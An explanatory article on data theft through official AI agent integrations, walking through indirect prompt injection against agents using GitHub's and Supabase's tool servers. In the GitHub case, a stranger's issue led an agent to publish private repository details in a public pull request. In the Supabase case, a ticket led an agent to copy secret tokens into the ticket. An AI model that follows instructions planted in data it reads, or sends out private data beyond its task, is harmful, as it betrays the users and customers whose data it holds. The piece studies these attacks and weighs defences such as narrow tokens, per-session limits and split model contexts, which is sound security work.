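# Data theft through the official AI tool integrations of GitHub, Supabase, Salesforce and other software services

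## How agents use a vendor's tool server, and how text in a ticket can steer them

Many software companies now offer official integrations that connect artificial intelligence (AI) agents to their customers' accounts. An agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling software tools in a loop. Through an integration, it can read and change the code a customer keeps on GitHub, the tables in a Supabase database or the sales records in Salesforce. From May 2025 onwards, security researchers showed in a series of products that an outsider can sometimes make such an agent disclose the customer's private data by writing text that the agent reads. A few sentences in a bug report or support ticket may be enough, and the outsider doesn't need a password or have to alter any software.

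### The loop and the protocol

Suppose a developer asks an agent to look through the open tickets and fix the easy ones. The agent's model only produces text, so it cannot open a ticket by itself. The client, the application in which the developer runs the agent (such as Claude Desktop or Cursor), sends the model the request and a list of available tools. The model replies with the name of a tool and the values to pass to it. The client sends that call to the service and adds the result to the model's context, the text from which the model generates its next output. The model then calls another tool or finishes. A task may take two rounds or two hundred, and the results of earlier calls help determine each new call.

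The Model Context Protocol (MCP) standardises the messages in this loop. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced it in November 2024. To let agents use its service, a company writes a tool server, a program that offers tools for that service. Any client that supports MCP can use the server. The client requests a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a definition of the inputs it accepts. It can then call the tools and receive results, often as plain text. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the MCP specification, describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and invoke them on its own, based on the context and the user's request.

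By May 2026 the US National Security Agency was describing MCP as the de facto standard for connecting AI services (*Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, 2026). In July the project that maintains the protocol reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main developer kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Downloads are a poor measure of the number of users, but in the same announcement Honeycomb, a software monitoring company, reports that agents now make nearly 20% of the interactive queries on its service each month.

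An integration is official when the company that runs the service also makes the integration. GitHub and Supabase each publish their own tool server. GitHub's is an open-source program separate from the GitHub platform itself, according to heise's *Attack via GitHub MCP server*. Other vendors build an agent into their product, sometimes without MCP, and the loop is much the same. Customers have good reason to trust an official integration's code, but the vendor doesn't write the tickets and comments that pass through it.

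### Whose authority the agent uses

A tool server needs a credential to use the service. This is usually a token, a string that stands in for the user's password, which the user grants when setting up the integration. Sometimes the credential belongs to a service account, an account made for a program, with its own permissions. Either way, the service checks the credential and carries out any call it allows, but cannot check whether the user wanted that call.

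The credential often gives an agent far more access than its task requires. According to the NSA, a user of GitHub's server grants blanket access, so the tools may be able to read and write across all of the user's repositories, public and private. Sorting one public project's bug reports needs only a small fraction of that access. MCP allows narrower grants, since a server may list only the tools that the caller's permissions cover. But someone has to choose the narrow grant before knowing what tasks the agent will get later, and a broad token avoids having to choose again.

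### Approval, and why users switch it off

In principle, the user can stop an agent from misusing a broad credential, because many clients can pause before a tool call and ask for permission. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that a human always be able to deny a call, and that clients show the user a tool's inputs before sending them, to prevent data leaks. However, the protocol does not require any particular form of interaction, and the NSA notes that some clients have no way to record an approval.

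Where permission prompts do exist, people stop reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) has the most data on this. It reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the agent's plans, so they are evidently capable of saying no. In a controlled experiment, 1,053 paid testers worked through a coding session in which one prompt showed a plainly dangerous command, and only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

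Anthropic was arguing for an automated replacement that blocked 89% of the same commands, and its testers may have been careless because none of their own code was at risk. But independent research also points to approval fatigue, in which repeated permission requests wear down people's attention. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more for *Let the Agent Do It?*. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time and 20.6% said they approved requests by default. One interviewee complained that prompts defeat the purpose of a faster tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

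Many users switch off the approval prompts. By Anthropic's count, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents causing trouble with users' files, and in 80 of them the user had let actions run without a prompt. Clicking "always allow" is a milder version of the same choice. It spares the user the next prompt, but according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), it also silently widens what the user is trusting. The paper also finds that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, which gives even an attentive user little to judge by.

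*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. They had moved from approving steps to watching the work, so it would be unfair to put their use of automatic approval down to laziness alone. Watching is a reasonable way to catch an agent that drifts off course over twenty minutes, but it may be too slow to stop a leak, which can take a single call.

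In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 98.1% of respondents were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds. This is a sensible way to prevent deleted files, but it leaves a risk of data theft, because the agent reads both a stranger's instructions and the private data it later gives away. In the same survey, 61.7% said they would never grant access they recognised as sensitive, but a request to list tickets or query a table seldom looks sensitive.

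### Why the model may obey a ticket

When the agent fetches a ticket, the client labels the text as a tool result before adding it to the context. Developers train models to treat text labeled as the user's as commands and text labeled as a tool result as information. But the model receives the request, the labels and the ticket as one sequence of tokens (word fragments), and it produces its next output from the whole sequence.

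Untrusted text is any content the agent reads that an outsider could have written. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in untrusted text so that the agent follows them as if its user had given them. The injection is "indirect" because the attacker never types anything to the agent and may have no access to it. The programmer Simon Willison coined "prompt injection" in 2022, naming it after SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them.

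The comparison with SQL injection has a flaw that affects what vendors can fix. Programmers stop SQL injection by sending the command and the user's input to the database separately, so the database cannot run the input as a command. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that nothing equivalent exists for a language model. The model has no separate place for data and only predicts the next token. He gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs, where a candidate hides a line telling the model to approve the application and the model treats that line as an instruction instead of data.

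Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models internally separate text according to its label, and found that they mostly don't. They put identical passages under different labels and trained simple classifiers to identify the label from a model's internal activity. Because the passages were the same, the classifiers could learn only the effect of the label. The researchers then took messages written by real users and labelled them as tool results. If the label determined how the models represented the text, the classifiers' score for "user" should have dropped to about zero. Across four models it stayed between 76% and 88%, which suggests that the models represent text that sounds like a user as user text, even when it is labelled as a tool result.

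The same measure correlated with whether attacks succeeded. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent upload a private file while it summarised a web page, the attack succeeded 2% of the time when the injected command scored lowest as coming from the user, and 70% when it scored highest.

These results come from four models of moderate size and don't show that models obey whatever they read. In another of the paper's experiments, plain injected commands failed at least 98% of the time against most of the models, but a reworked version of the attack succeeded in 56% to 70% of attempts. Ye and colleagues infer that the models had learned to recognise familiar attacks without learning to tell who was speaking. This defence offers some protection but is unreliable, and an attacker who can file one ticket can usually file another with different wording.

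### The confused deputy

Security engineers have an older name for the position the agent is in. A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that somebody without that authority tricks into using it for him. The deputy here is the agent, the authority is the user's token, and the trickster is the author of the ticket. (Model Context Protocol's *Security best practices* uses the term more narrowly, for attacks on MCP proxy servers.)

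Engineers can usually repair a classical confused deputy, but David C thinks language models are "inherently confusable", so designers should assume the trick will sometimes work and limit what it can achieve. He repeats a rule that came out of an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An agent that has just read a stranger's ticket could then do only what the stranger could do. The rule is attractively simple, but it would hamper agents that answer support tickets, because they usually have to look up things that the person asking cannot.

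### The lethal trifecta as a test

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, offers a way to see when the trick can cost somebody their data. His trifecta is a combination of three capabilities in one agent. As a test for a single session it comes to this:

- **U (untrusted text):** the agent can read something an attacker can write.
- **P (private data):** the agent can read something the attacker should not see.
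- **W (a way out):** the agent can write or send somewhere the attacker can read.

A leak of this kind is possible only if U, P and W are all present. Their presence doesn't make a leak certain, since the model may ignore the instructions or the user may refuse a call. An invented case shows how little it takes:

1. A visitor fills in a furniture shop's public help form and adds, below a complaint about a table, a request that any AI assistant include the shop's wholesale prices in its reply.
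2. An employee asks an agent to deal with the day's tickets.
3. The agent calls the tool that reads tickets, and the visitor's text enters its context (U).
4. The agent calls the tool that reads the price list, which the employee's token covers (P).
5. The agent posts a reply on the ticket with the prices in it, and the visitor reads the reply (W).

The visitor can't steal the prices if any one of the three conditions is missing. If only staff can file tickets, the visitor can't get instructions to the agent. If the token doesn't cover the price list, the agent can't read it, even when it follows the visitor's instructions. And if the agent saves its replies as drafts for the employee to check, the visitor sees them only if the employee sends them. The test covers only theft, so the shop could still face other attacks, such as an injected instruction to delete tickets, which needs neither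 P nor W.

W is the condition people most easily miss. Willison counts any tool that can make a web request, load an image or offer the user a link to click. An ordinary write tool, such as one that posts a comment, also meets the condition, as in the furniture shop. Vendors' fixes have usually targeted W by blocking the particular channel a researcher had used.

The test applies to the whole session, which may have several tool servers connected. One server can supply the stranger's text, another the private data and a third the way out, so that each passes the test alone but the combination fails it. Under the isolation principle in the Model Context Protocol documentation, a server should not see the whole conversation or look into other servers. This keeps one server from spying on another but does little to prevent dangerous combinations, because the client holds the full conversation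 and the same model can receive results from every server. Willison complains that MCP encourages people to mix tools in this way, and no single vendor can protect them from a combination it didn't choose. GitHub's server alone had U, P and W, as researchers showed in May 2025.

### Tools that work as intended

Some attacks involving MCP instead depend on the victim installing a malicious tool server. In a case the NSA describes, researchers connected such a server to a client that also had a trusted server for WhatsApp. The malicious server showed a harmless tool description at installation, then later changed it to one that manipulated the agent into exposing the user's messages. Tool servers can also have ordinary bugs. PortSwigger's *MCP server vulnerabilities* covers these, for instance a server that hides a tool from some users but doesn't stop them from calling it.

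Nobody at the furniture shop installed anything hostile, and the tool server had no bug. The ticket reader read tickets, the price tool returned prices to an employee entitled to see them, and the reply tool posted a reply. The GitHub demonstration also used no bug in GitHub's server, according to heise. Installing only official servers and auditing their code protect well against malicious or defective servers, but an audit of the shop's server would have found nothing to repair.

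## May 2025: a public GitHub issue exposes private repositories

GitHub stores each project in a repository. Anyone can read a public repository and file an issue on it, which is a post that reports a bug or requests a change. Only people the owner has given access can see a private repository. On 26 May 2025, Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner of Invariant Labs, a security company in Zurich, published a demonstration in which an agent using GitHub's official tool server followed instructions in a stranger's issue and copied information from private repositories into a public one. About 14,000 GitHub users had starred, or bookmarked, the server, according to Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025). It was still a preview release, according to DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP*.

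### How the data got out

The researchers played both attacker and victim. The victim's GitHub account had one public repository, a simple Pac-Man game, and several private ones with personal projects and sensitive information about the owner. They connected the account to Claude Desktop, running the then very new Claude 4 Opus, with a credential that covered public and private repositories alike. The attack had five steps:

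1. An outsider files an issue on the game's repository. It reads like a fan's request to give the author more recognition, and it asks for details from the author's other repositories.
2. The owner types a request to Claude, which survives in AI Incident Database's *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025): "Have a look at issues in my open source repo pacman and address them!"
3. The agent lists the issues, and the outsider's text enters its context (U).
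4. The agent looks up the owner's other repositories and reads private ones (P).
5. The agent writes what it found into a new version of the game's README, the document on a repository's front page, and submits this as a pull request on the public repository (W).

A pull request is a proposed change, which the owner can accept or reject. Rejecting this one would not have kept the information private. The text never reached the README, but, as heise pointed out, everybody could read the pull request. It revealed the names of private repositories, including one called Jupiter Star, along with the owner's salary and plan to move to South America. The outsider needed no more access than any GitHub user has.

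In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, a short note on the disclosure, Willison remarked that GitHub's server alone supplied the three ingredients he had worried people would bring together by combining several servers.

The owner's wording makes this case harder than the furniture shop's. An employee answering a complaint about a table has no reason to follow instructions in it about wholesale prices. But the owner here told the agent to address the issues, which normally means making the requested changes. Programmers made this point in *GitHub MCP exploited*, a discussion on the forum Hacker News, noting that people use coding agents to turn issues into changes. Even a model that could perfectly separate its user's words from everyone else's would still have to decide which of a stranger's requests to carry out. Adding a paragraph about the author to a README is a normal request, but it caused harm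 here because the agent took the material from private repositories.

### What one run can establish

Invariant published the full record of the session, so readers can follow every tool call. The record is good evidence that the attack could work against a current model and an unmodified server. Invariant didn't report how many attempts it made or how many succeeded, so we can't tell from the record how often the attack works.

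Invariant also says that the weakness affects any agent using GitHub's server, whatever the model, and that many off-the-shelf injection detectors miss the attack. It gives no figures for either claim, and its experiments focused on Claude Desktop. Still, none of the five steps depends on Claude, and Levi's *GitLost* reported in 2026 the same route from a public issue to private repositories in GitHub's own agent workflows. Any agent with this access therefore seems exposed, though some models will resist the attack far more often than others.

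Some retellings made the demonstration sound like a crime, although the only account that lost data was the researchers' own. Docker's *MCP Horror Stories* (2025) calls it a "data heist", in a series advertised as covering real incidents in which hackers broke into companies.

The demonstration also assumed that the owner had stopped checking what the agent did. By default, Claude Desktop asks for permission before each tool call. In Invariant's scenario, the owner had chosen "Always Allow", which the company says many users do. One Hacker News commenter objected that the attack therefore requires the victim to turn off a protection despite a prominent warning. The evidence on approval fatigue mostly supports Invariant's claim about how users behave. But this owner would have had unusually good clues from the permission prompts. After asking about a Pac-Man game, they would have seen a request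 to read a file in Jupiter Star, and then a request to publish text containing their own salary.

An owner can lose those clues by accident. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a paper on how users authorise MCP tools, explains that approval applies to a tool regardless of the particular call. An owner who clicks "always allow" when the agent first reads a file from the game has therefore also approved reading files from every private repository the credential covers. The paper argues for offering users narrower choices, such as which files an agent may attach to an email and who may receive them.

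### Toxic agent flows

Invariant calls this attack a toxic agent flow, in which an attacker uses indirect prompt injection to trigger a harmful sequence of tool calls. Snyk's *Understanding Toxic Flows in MCP and the Hidden Risk of AI-Native Systems* later defined the term more precisely, as a sequence of actions that leads from an attacker's instructions to sensitive data and then to a way of sending that data out. No single step has to be malicious. Willison's trifecta lists what an agent can do, whereas a toxic flow is a specific sequence of tool calls. The order matters because an agent that posts its public reply before it opens the private file hasn't leaked the file.

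Others adopted the term. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026) uses it for the GitHub attack, and Thoughtworks' *Toxic flow analysis for AI* describes searching for such flows as a promising technique in its early stages.

In July 2025 Invariant Labs (2025), by then the research division of the security company Snyk, released a preview of a scanner that does this search. The scanner draws a graph of the tools an agent has and the orders in which it could call them. It marks which tools bring in untrusted text, which handle sensitive data and which can send data out, then looks for paths that include all three kinds. Invariant automated the search because a model chooses its calls while it runs, so an engineer working by hand would have to consider every possible combination of tools, and twenty tools make more than a million combinations.

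For a single server, the problem is easier than that number suggests, because you only need to identify which tools supply U, P and W. With GitHub's server and a broad credential, these are the issue tools, file tools and pull-request tools for almost everyone who reads strangers' issues. A scanner can correctly warn all of these users, but it can't predict whether their models will obey the next malicious issue. It should be more useful to someone who has connected several servers and no longer remembers what some of them do.

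Invariant had a commercial interest in the problem. In its May disclosure, it described the attack as one of the first found by its automated analyser, recommended two of its own products, a scanner called MCP-scan and a rule enforcer called Guardrails, and invited readers to ask about its early-access programme. This doesn't cast doubt on the session record, which anyone can read, but it is a reason for caution about how severe Invariant says the problem is, and about its remark that ordinary token permissions are often too rigid, which is also an argument for buying Guardrails. DevClass judged that such tools "are not a complete fix either".

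### A "critical vulnerability" without a flaw in the code

The disclosure opens by describing a "critical vulnerability" in the GitHub integration, but later says the problem is architectural, "not a flaw in the GitHub MCP server code itself", and that GitHub alone cannot resolve it by patching the server. Both statements can be true if a vulnerability is anything an attacker can exploit, though whether the word fits is still disputed. A reader who stops after the first paragraph will look for an update to install, and there was none. *Exfil through an approved tool*, a later write-up by an independent developer, found no CVE (the public identifier for a recognised software vulnerability) and no response from GitHub. It also says that in August 2025 somebody filed a report on the server's project page reproducing the attack, and that the report lapsed without an official reply.

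Invariant said GitHub couldn't fix this alone, but some programmers in the Hacker News thread thought GitHub could do a good deal. One pointed out that the server holds the token and carries out the calls, so it could ask the user to confirm before an agent writes to a public repository. Another wanted the server to refuse any mixture of public and private repositories. A third asked how the server could detect that two separate calls were related.

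The third objection is not decisive, because a server could in principle keep track of the calls in a session. But it still couldn't determine whether the owner wanted those calls, and an owner may want a summary of a private project on a public page. GitHub therefore can't make leaks harder without hindering some legitimate work. Its first later change, which GitHub (2025) announced that August, checks calls involving public repositories for secrets such as access tokens, but not for private information such as a salary.

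### One repository per session

Invariant's most concrete proposal is to limit an agent to one repository per session. Its example policy for Guardrails compares the tool calls in a session and blocks any call that names a different repository or owner from an earlier one. In the demonstration, the agent starts with the Pac-Man game, so the policy would block a call to read a file in Jupiter Star. The advantage of this policy is that it doesn't need to recognise malicious text, so it protects the private files even if the agent follows the stranger's instructions.

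Docker built a working version in August 2025. A script between the client and GitHub's server records the first repository the agent uses and rejects calls to any other. In the published test, the script allowed a read from a public repository and blocked a read from a private one. The test used two prepared calls, so it shows that the script enforces the rule, but it is weaker evidence of how well the rule works when a hijacked agent tries one tool after another.

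Docker overstates the rule's strength by calling it "bulletproof". Some tools list or search all of a user's repositories, so calls to them don't specify a single repository to compare. The policy must either forbid such calls or allow them. If it allows them, the agent can still learn and publish the names of private repositories, and such names were part of the May leak.

The rule also interferes with ordinary work. A developer who has changed a shared library may want the agent to update the program that depends on it in another repository. A company may want to copy a public bug report into a private repository where its staff plan their work. Contributors to someone else's project usually make changes in a fork, their own copy of the repository, and submit them from there. The fork has a different owner, so the policy would stop the agent from editing it after reading an issue in the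 original project. Invariant says its policy maintains "full functionality within authorized boundaries", which is true only if those boundaries are limited to a single repository.

A commenter in the Hacker News thread suggested marking a session as tainted once the agent has read private data, then blocking all public writes. This would have stopped the pull request in the demonstration but still let the agent work across two private repositories. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a fixed limit that GitHub has since adopted for its agent workflows, in which the owner lists the repositories an agent may access.

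### A token for one repository

Many developers in the Hacker News thread said the agent would have had nothing to leak if the owner had given it a token for the Pac-Man repository alone. GitHub (2022) introduced such "fine-grained" tokens in October 2022. They let the owner restrict access to selected repositories and set each of more than 50 permissions to no access, read, or read and write. The older "classic" tokens have broader scopes, and the "repo" scope gives access to every private repository the user can reach, with no time limit.

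The developers are right that a fine-grained token that doesn't cover the owner's private repositories stops the demonstrated attack. If the agent reads the malicious issue and tries to open a private repository, GitHub refuses. This protection works even if the model obeys the issue and the owner has clicked "always allow", and it needs no extra software between the client and the server. The agent may still encounter hostile text, because fine-grained tokens can always read every public repository on GitHub.

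*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) agrees that a token with read access to only the one repository would have prevented the attack, but also considers the user's later tasks. The next is to fix a failing build, for which the agent must write code, and the one after that may involve another repository. Even the demonstration required more than read access, since an agent needs write access to address issues by proposing changes. The owner could make a new token for every task or keep widening the old one. On Hacker News, Beurer-Kellner also agreed that overly broad tokens were part of the problem, but said people want general agents that they don't have to unlock for each repository.

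Several other commenters confirmed this from experience. They had looked at GitHub's long list of permissions, failed to find the right combination and made a token with access to everything. One commenter replied that this is no excuse for making such tokens. That may be fair as a judgment about responsibility, but a safeguard will not protect many people if competent programmers give up on it.

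Some users can't choose the narrower, fine-grained token. GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* lists tasks it doesn't support, including contributing to public repositories where the user isn't a member, working as an outside collaborator and using several organisations at once. For these tasks GitHub still directs people to classic tokens, which reach every repository the user can access. This matters because people who contribute to other people's public projects are especially likely to have an agent read strangers' issues. Since January 2026 the tool server has hidden tools that a classic token's scopes don't permit, according to GitHub (2026), but those scopes can't restrict access to particular private repositories. GitHub also limits each user to 50 fine-grained tokens, which affects only people who want a separate token for each of many repositories.

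A token for one repository can also give the agent access to private data, because even a public repository can contain some. GitHub has separate permissions for alerts about leaked passwords and for security advisories, which may describe vulnerabilities that the owner hasn't yet fixed. If the token includes these permissions and the agent has tools to read the alerts or advisories, then U, P and W are all present in one repository. The one-repository-per-session rule doesn't prevent this, since every call names the same repository. The owner can leave those permissions out, but then the agent can't help with the alerts.

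The *MCP vulnerability catalog* (2026) rates the GitHub attack as only partly preventable, even if users have narrow tokens, follow the session rule and avoid "Always Allow" on untrusted content. That rating is reasonable for GitHub's users as a whole, but it is too pessimistic for someone who maintains one public project and wants help with its issues, because a narrow token with no access to alerts or advisories blocks the attack in that case.

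One commenter used a second GitHub account to limit what a coding agent could access. Google's agent, Jules, had requested access to all his repositories, so he created an account with access only to the ones he wanted Jules to work on and connected Jules to that. Another commenter replied that GitHub's settings let him restrict Jules to a list of repositories. But a second account also works for people who have to use classic tokens, because a token can't access anything that the account that created it can't. This prevents a leak like the one in May as long as nobody gives the second account access to both a private and a public repository.

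## Mid-2025: a support ticket exposes a Supabase database

Supabase hosts PostgreSQL databases for people who build apps, and its official tool server lets an agent query them. In early July 2025, about six weeks after the GitHub disclosure, the company General Analysis showed that a customer's support message could make a developer's agent copy secret keys from such a database and post them in the customer's own ticket. A Hacker News discussion from 8 July, *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (2025), reused the company's headline and drew 478 comments. The GitHub attack had used separate tools to read issues, open files and propose changes, while this attack used one tool for everything. The database also had access rules that looked as if they should have prevented the theft.

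### The application and its access rules

General Analysis built a small customer-support application for the demonstration. Its database had three tables, according to *Runtime Defense Against Prompt Injection in Supabase MCP*, a write-up by Tansive, which makes a tool for restricting agents. Two tables held support tickets and their messages, and the third, `integration_tokens`, held secret keys. Customers could open tickets and add messages. A developer occasionally asked the agent in Cursor, a code editor, to list recent tickets, and the agent fetched them through Supabase's server.

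The researchers had turned on row-level security (RLS), a PostgreSQL feature that limits which rows of a table each user may see or change. A table's owner sets the limits by writing policies. Supabase's *Row Level Security* compares a policy to an extra WHERE clause added to every query. A WHERE clause specifies which rows to return. If the policy lets customers read messages in their own tickets, a customer who requests all messages gets only those. If the owner turns RLS on but writes no policy, ordinary users get no rows, according to PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies*.

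The data a user may see depends on the role, the database identity under which a query runs. Supabase's *Postgres Roles* lists `anon` for visitors who haven't signed in, `authenticated` for those who have, and `service_role` for elevated access. An application's server may need elevated access for jobs that involve many customers' data, such as sending invoices. Policies don't restrict `service_role`, so Supabase tells developers to keep it on the server, away from users. Commenters on Hacker News quote the original post as saying that Cursor's agent queried the database as `service_role`.

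### Who can see which rows

An invented bicycle-hire company shows what this means in practice. Its messages table has two rows:

| Message | Ticket | Customer | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 11 | Ana | My invoice has the wrong address. |
| 102 | 12 | Vic | A question about a booking, then a request that the developer's agent copy the token table into this ticket |

Its `integration_tokens` table also has two:

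| Service | Token |
|---|---|
| Payments | pay-111 |
| Email | mail-222 |

The company's policies let customers read and add messages in their own tickets, and let support workers do so in every ticket. It has written no policy for the tokens. The three parties therefore have this access:

| | Ana's ticket | Vic's ticket | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vic | None | Read, add | None |
| Support worker | Read, add | Read, add | None |
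| Developer's agent (`service_role`) | Read, add, change, delete | Read, add, change, delete | Read, add, change, delete |

Vic addresses his request to the developer's agent because it has more access than the support worker, who can't read the tokens either. The message in the real demonstration similarly included a friendly question for the application's support bot, but the rest was addressed to the agent in Cursor. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) calls this a stored prompt injection, because the text stays in the database until somebody's agent reads it.

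The theft then takes five steps:

1. The developer asks the agent to show the latest open ticket.
2. The agent selects ticket 12 and its messages, and Vic's text enters its context (U).
3. The agent follows the text and selects every row of `integration_tokens` (P).
4. The agent inserts a new message, number 103, into ticket 12, with both tokens as its text (W).
5. Vic reloads his ticket and reads message 103.

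In General Analysis's version, the attacker could also delete the message after copying the tokens, according to Tansive.

The researchers had built the database, so they could easily name the token table in the attacker's text. A real outsider would have to guess the name or rely on the agent to find it. The agent could realistically do so, because Supabase's server has a tool that lists a database's tables.

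### Why row-level security did not help

Supabase and General Analysis seem to disagree about the role of RLS. General Analysis wrote, in passages quoted on Hacker News, that `service_role` bypasses all RLS protections. Supabase replied in September that MCP does not "bypass" RLS and that the protections "remain fully enforced", but added that a server may run with higher privileges, as this one did.

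The disagreement is mostly about the word "bypass", which PostgreSQL's manual uses as General Analysis does. In the manual, superusers and roles with a particular attribute "always bypass the row security system". PostgreSQL has good reasons to allow this. For instance, a backup made under row-level security could silently omit rows. The attacker didn't defeat the policies, because PostgreSQL correctly exempted the agent's role from them. But a developer who reads that row-level security remains fully enforced may conclude that it limits what the agent can read, when in this setup it didn't limit the agent at all.

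RLS did apply to the final step, but it let Vic read the tokens. His request for the ticket ran under the ordinary `authenticated` role, and message 103 belonged to one of his tickets, as the policy required. A policy like this checks who owns the ticket, not what the message contains, so the agent defeated its purpose by copying secrets from a table Vic couldn't read into a message on his ticket.

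A less powerful role would help only if it also lacked access to the tokens. The theft would still work if the agent ran as the developer and a policy let developers read the token table, but if the agent ran as Vic, step 3 would return nothing. Changing one credential can be enough to change what the agent can read. According to Supabase's *Why is my service role key client getting RLS errors*, a program that sends the service role key always bypasses RLS, but the same program is subject to the policies if a signed-in user's session replaces the key.

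Some commenters on Hacker News therefore wanted the agent to have no more access than the person who wrote the ticket, which is the rule David C repeats for confused deputies. One of them, vidarh, concluded that an agent that reads text by several people should keep only the permissions they all share. At the bicycle-hire company, Ana and Vic can each read only their own ticket, so under this rule an agent that had read both tickets would lose access to both. A developer could not then use it to find out what this week's complaints have in common.

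### One tool supplies the whole trifecta

The agent ran all three queries with `execute_sql`, a tool on Supabase's server that runs whatever SQL the agent writes. SQL is a general language for reading and changing databases, so this one tool provided the untrusted text, the private data and a means of sending data to the attacker. A cautious user of GitHub's server can work out which tools provide each of these and withhold some of them. With `execute_sql`, harmless and harmful calls differ only in the text of the query, so choosing "always allow" once approves them all.

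It is also hard to tell which queries can send data out. Adding a row to a database doesn't normally publish anything. Adding one to the messages table can expose data because the support application shows those rows to customers. In another application, the data might appear in a product description or a public profile. Supabase can't tell from the tool which tables an application will display, and an agent that reads only the database may not be able to tell either.

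Untrusted text can turn up almost anywhere. A commenter called saurik thought the support ticket was incidental, since an attacker could put instructions in the second line of a shipping address and wait for an agent to read it during an unrelated task. In the same thread, Willison gave other examples, including comments, error logs containing user input, and the user-agent string that identifies a visitor's browser, which many sites record for their statistics. Keeping agents away from the support queue would therefore have stopped this attack but left the rest of the database unsafe to read. Researchers also reported similar weaknesses in the servers of Neon and Heroku.

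### An artificial database and a realistic mistake

Supabase accepts in its own retelling that the attack could happen, but neither it nor Tansive gives a success rate. The researchers had designed the database and used a single client. One commenter found the application simplistic and thought a realistic one would make more use of separate roles and privileges. A Supabase engineer said in the Hacker News thread that the published attack had stopped working after changes the company made a few weeks earlier, though he called these only mitigations.

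Supabase lists Cursor among the clients that require approval for each tool call, so the attack also depended on the developer having switched approval off or approved a call without noticing what it did, as in the GitHub case. Supabase warns that part of a query may be off the screen when the user approves it.

Many commenters blamed the developer for connecting an agent to live data. One, tptacek, did not think it was crazy to use such a server during development, but called it "insane" to point Cursor at a production database, the one that real customers use. A development copy protects against this attack because outsiders cannot file tickets in it and its tokens can be fake.

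Supabase at first disputed the setup on the same grounds. It then decided that the mistake was realistic, because many people who build software by prompting an agent have no separate test environment and work directly on the live database. The company gives no figures for this, but its judgment deserves some weight because it deals with these customers every day and had little to gain by conceding the point.

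As of September 2025, nobody had reported a leak from a Supabase customer's database through MCP. This is only partly reassuring, because, as one commenter remarked, the people who give agents full access may be the least likely to keep the records that would reveal a theft. Willison was surprised that there had been so few real attacks, and suspected that MCP servers weren't yet common enough for attackers to bother with.

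General Analysis had a commercial interest in the problem, since its co-founder said in the thread that the company was working on guardrails for MCP. But his account was more measured than the company's headline. He said the vulnerability was technically not the responsibility of Supabase's server, and blamed untrusted data in the agent's context, models that can't distinguish instructions from data, and too much access for Cursor. The headline's "entire SQL database" fairly describes what `service_role` could read, although General Analysis stole only one table in its demonstration.

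### Keeping the tickets away from the SQL tool

The most detailed remedy in the thread came from tptacek, who had experience of assessing software for security flaws. He wanted to keep the text of support tickets away from any model that could run SQL. He compared the attack to cross-site scripting, an older trick in which a customer hides program code in a support ticket. The public website displays the code as harmless text, but a hastily built staff page runs it, and the attacker takes over the staff member's session. Web developers prevent this by escaping the text, which means marking it so that a browser displays it instead of running it. Language models have no equivalent of escaping or of the defence against SQL injection, but tptacek's remedy didn't depend on cleaning the tickets.

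His design uses two separate model contexts with ordinary code between them. In the first context, a model with no database tool reads the tickets and reports its findings in a fixed format. The code, which doesn't follow instructions written in tickets, checks the report and discards whatever doesn't fit. In the second context, a model that can query the database receives the checked report but never the original message.

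Suppose the developer at the bicycle-hire company wants to know how many customers have had the same problem as the latest one. The first model reads Vic's message and outputs "ticket 12, category: bookings". The code confirms that 12 is a number and that "bookings" is a permitted category. The second model then writes a query that counts recent tickets in that category. If the first model follows Vic's instructions, it still can't read the tokens. It might output the wrong category, which would make the count wrong. If it outputs a request for the token table instead, the code rejects it because that isn't a permitted category.

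The code will sometimes reject a perfectly innocent report as well. To tptacek this was acceptable, since the agent can simply try again.

The weak point is any part of the report that can hold free text. As saurik pointed out, if the report includes the customer's name, Vic can change his name to an instruction. The code passes the name to the second model, which can reach the whole database. So saurik wanted the main restriction between the second model and the database. In reply, tptacek said the code could remove suspicious characters and limit which tables a request could involve. To settle the matter, he suggested building such a system and inviting people to attack it. Although saurik was willing, the thread ended without a test.

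On free text, saurik has the better argument, because an instruction can consist entirely of ordinary words. The company could prevent this by passing on a customer number instead of a name, and otherwise allowing only numbers and fixed categories. But the second model could then no longer help with questions about what customers wrote, and its own queries might still return hostile text from an address or a profile. The second context therefore needs limits on what it can read, however carefully the code checks what comes from the first.

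Tansive enforces limits of this kind by checking each SQL query against the user's chosen role before passing it to Supabase's server. An "App Developer" can read support messages but not tokens, and a "DevOps Engineer" can read tokens but not support messages, so neither role lets the agent read both the attacker's message and the tokens. In its developer's published sessions, Tansive rejected the token query under the first role and the message query under the second. The developer acknowledges that PostgreSQL's own roles could have enforced the same limits here, but he preferred a separate program because it also works with other services.

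### Why Cursor could not keep them apart

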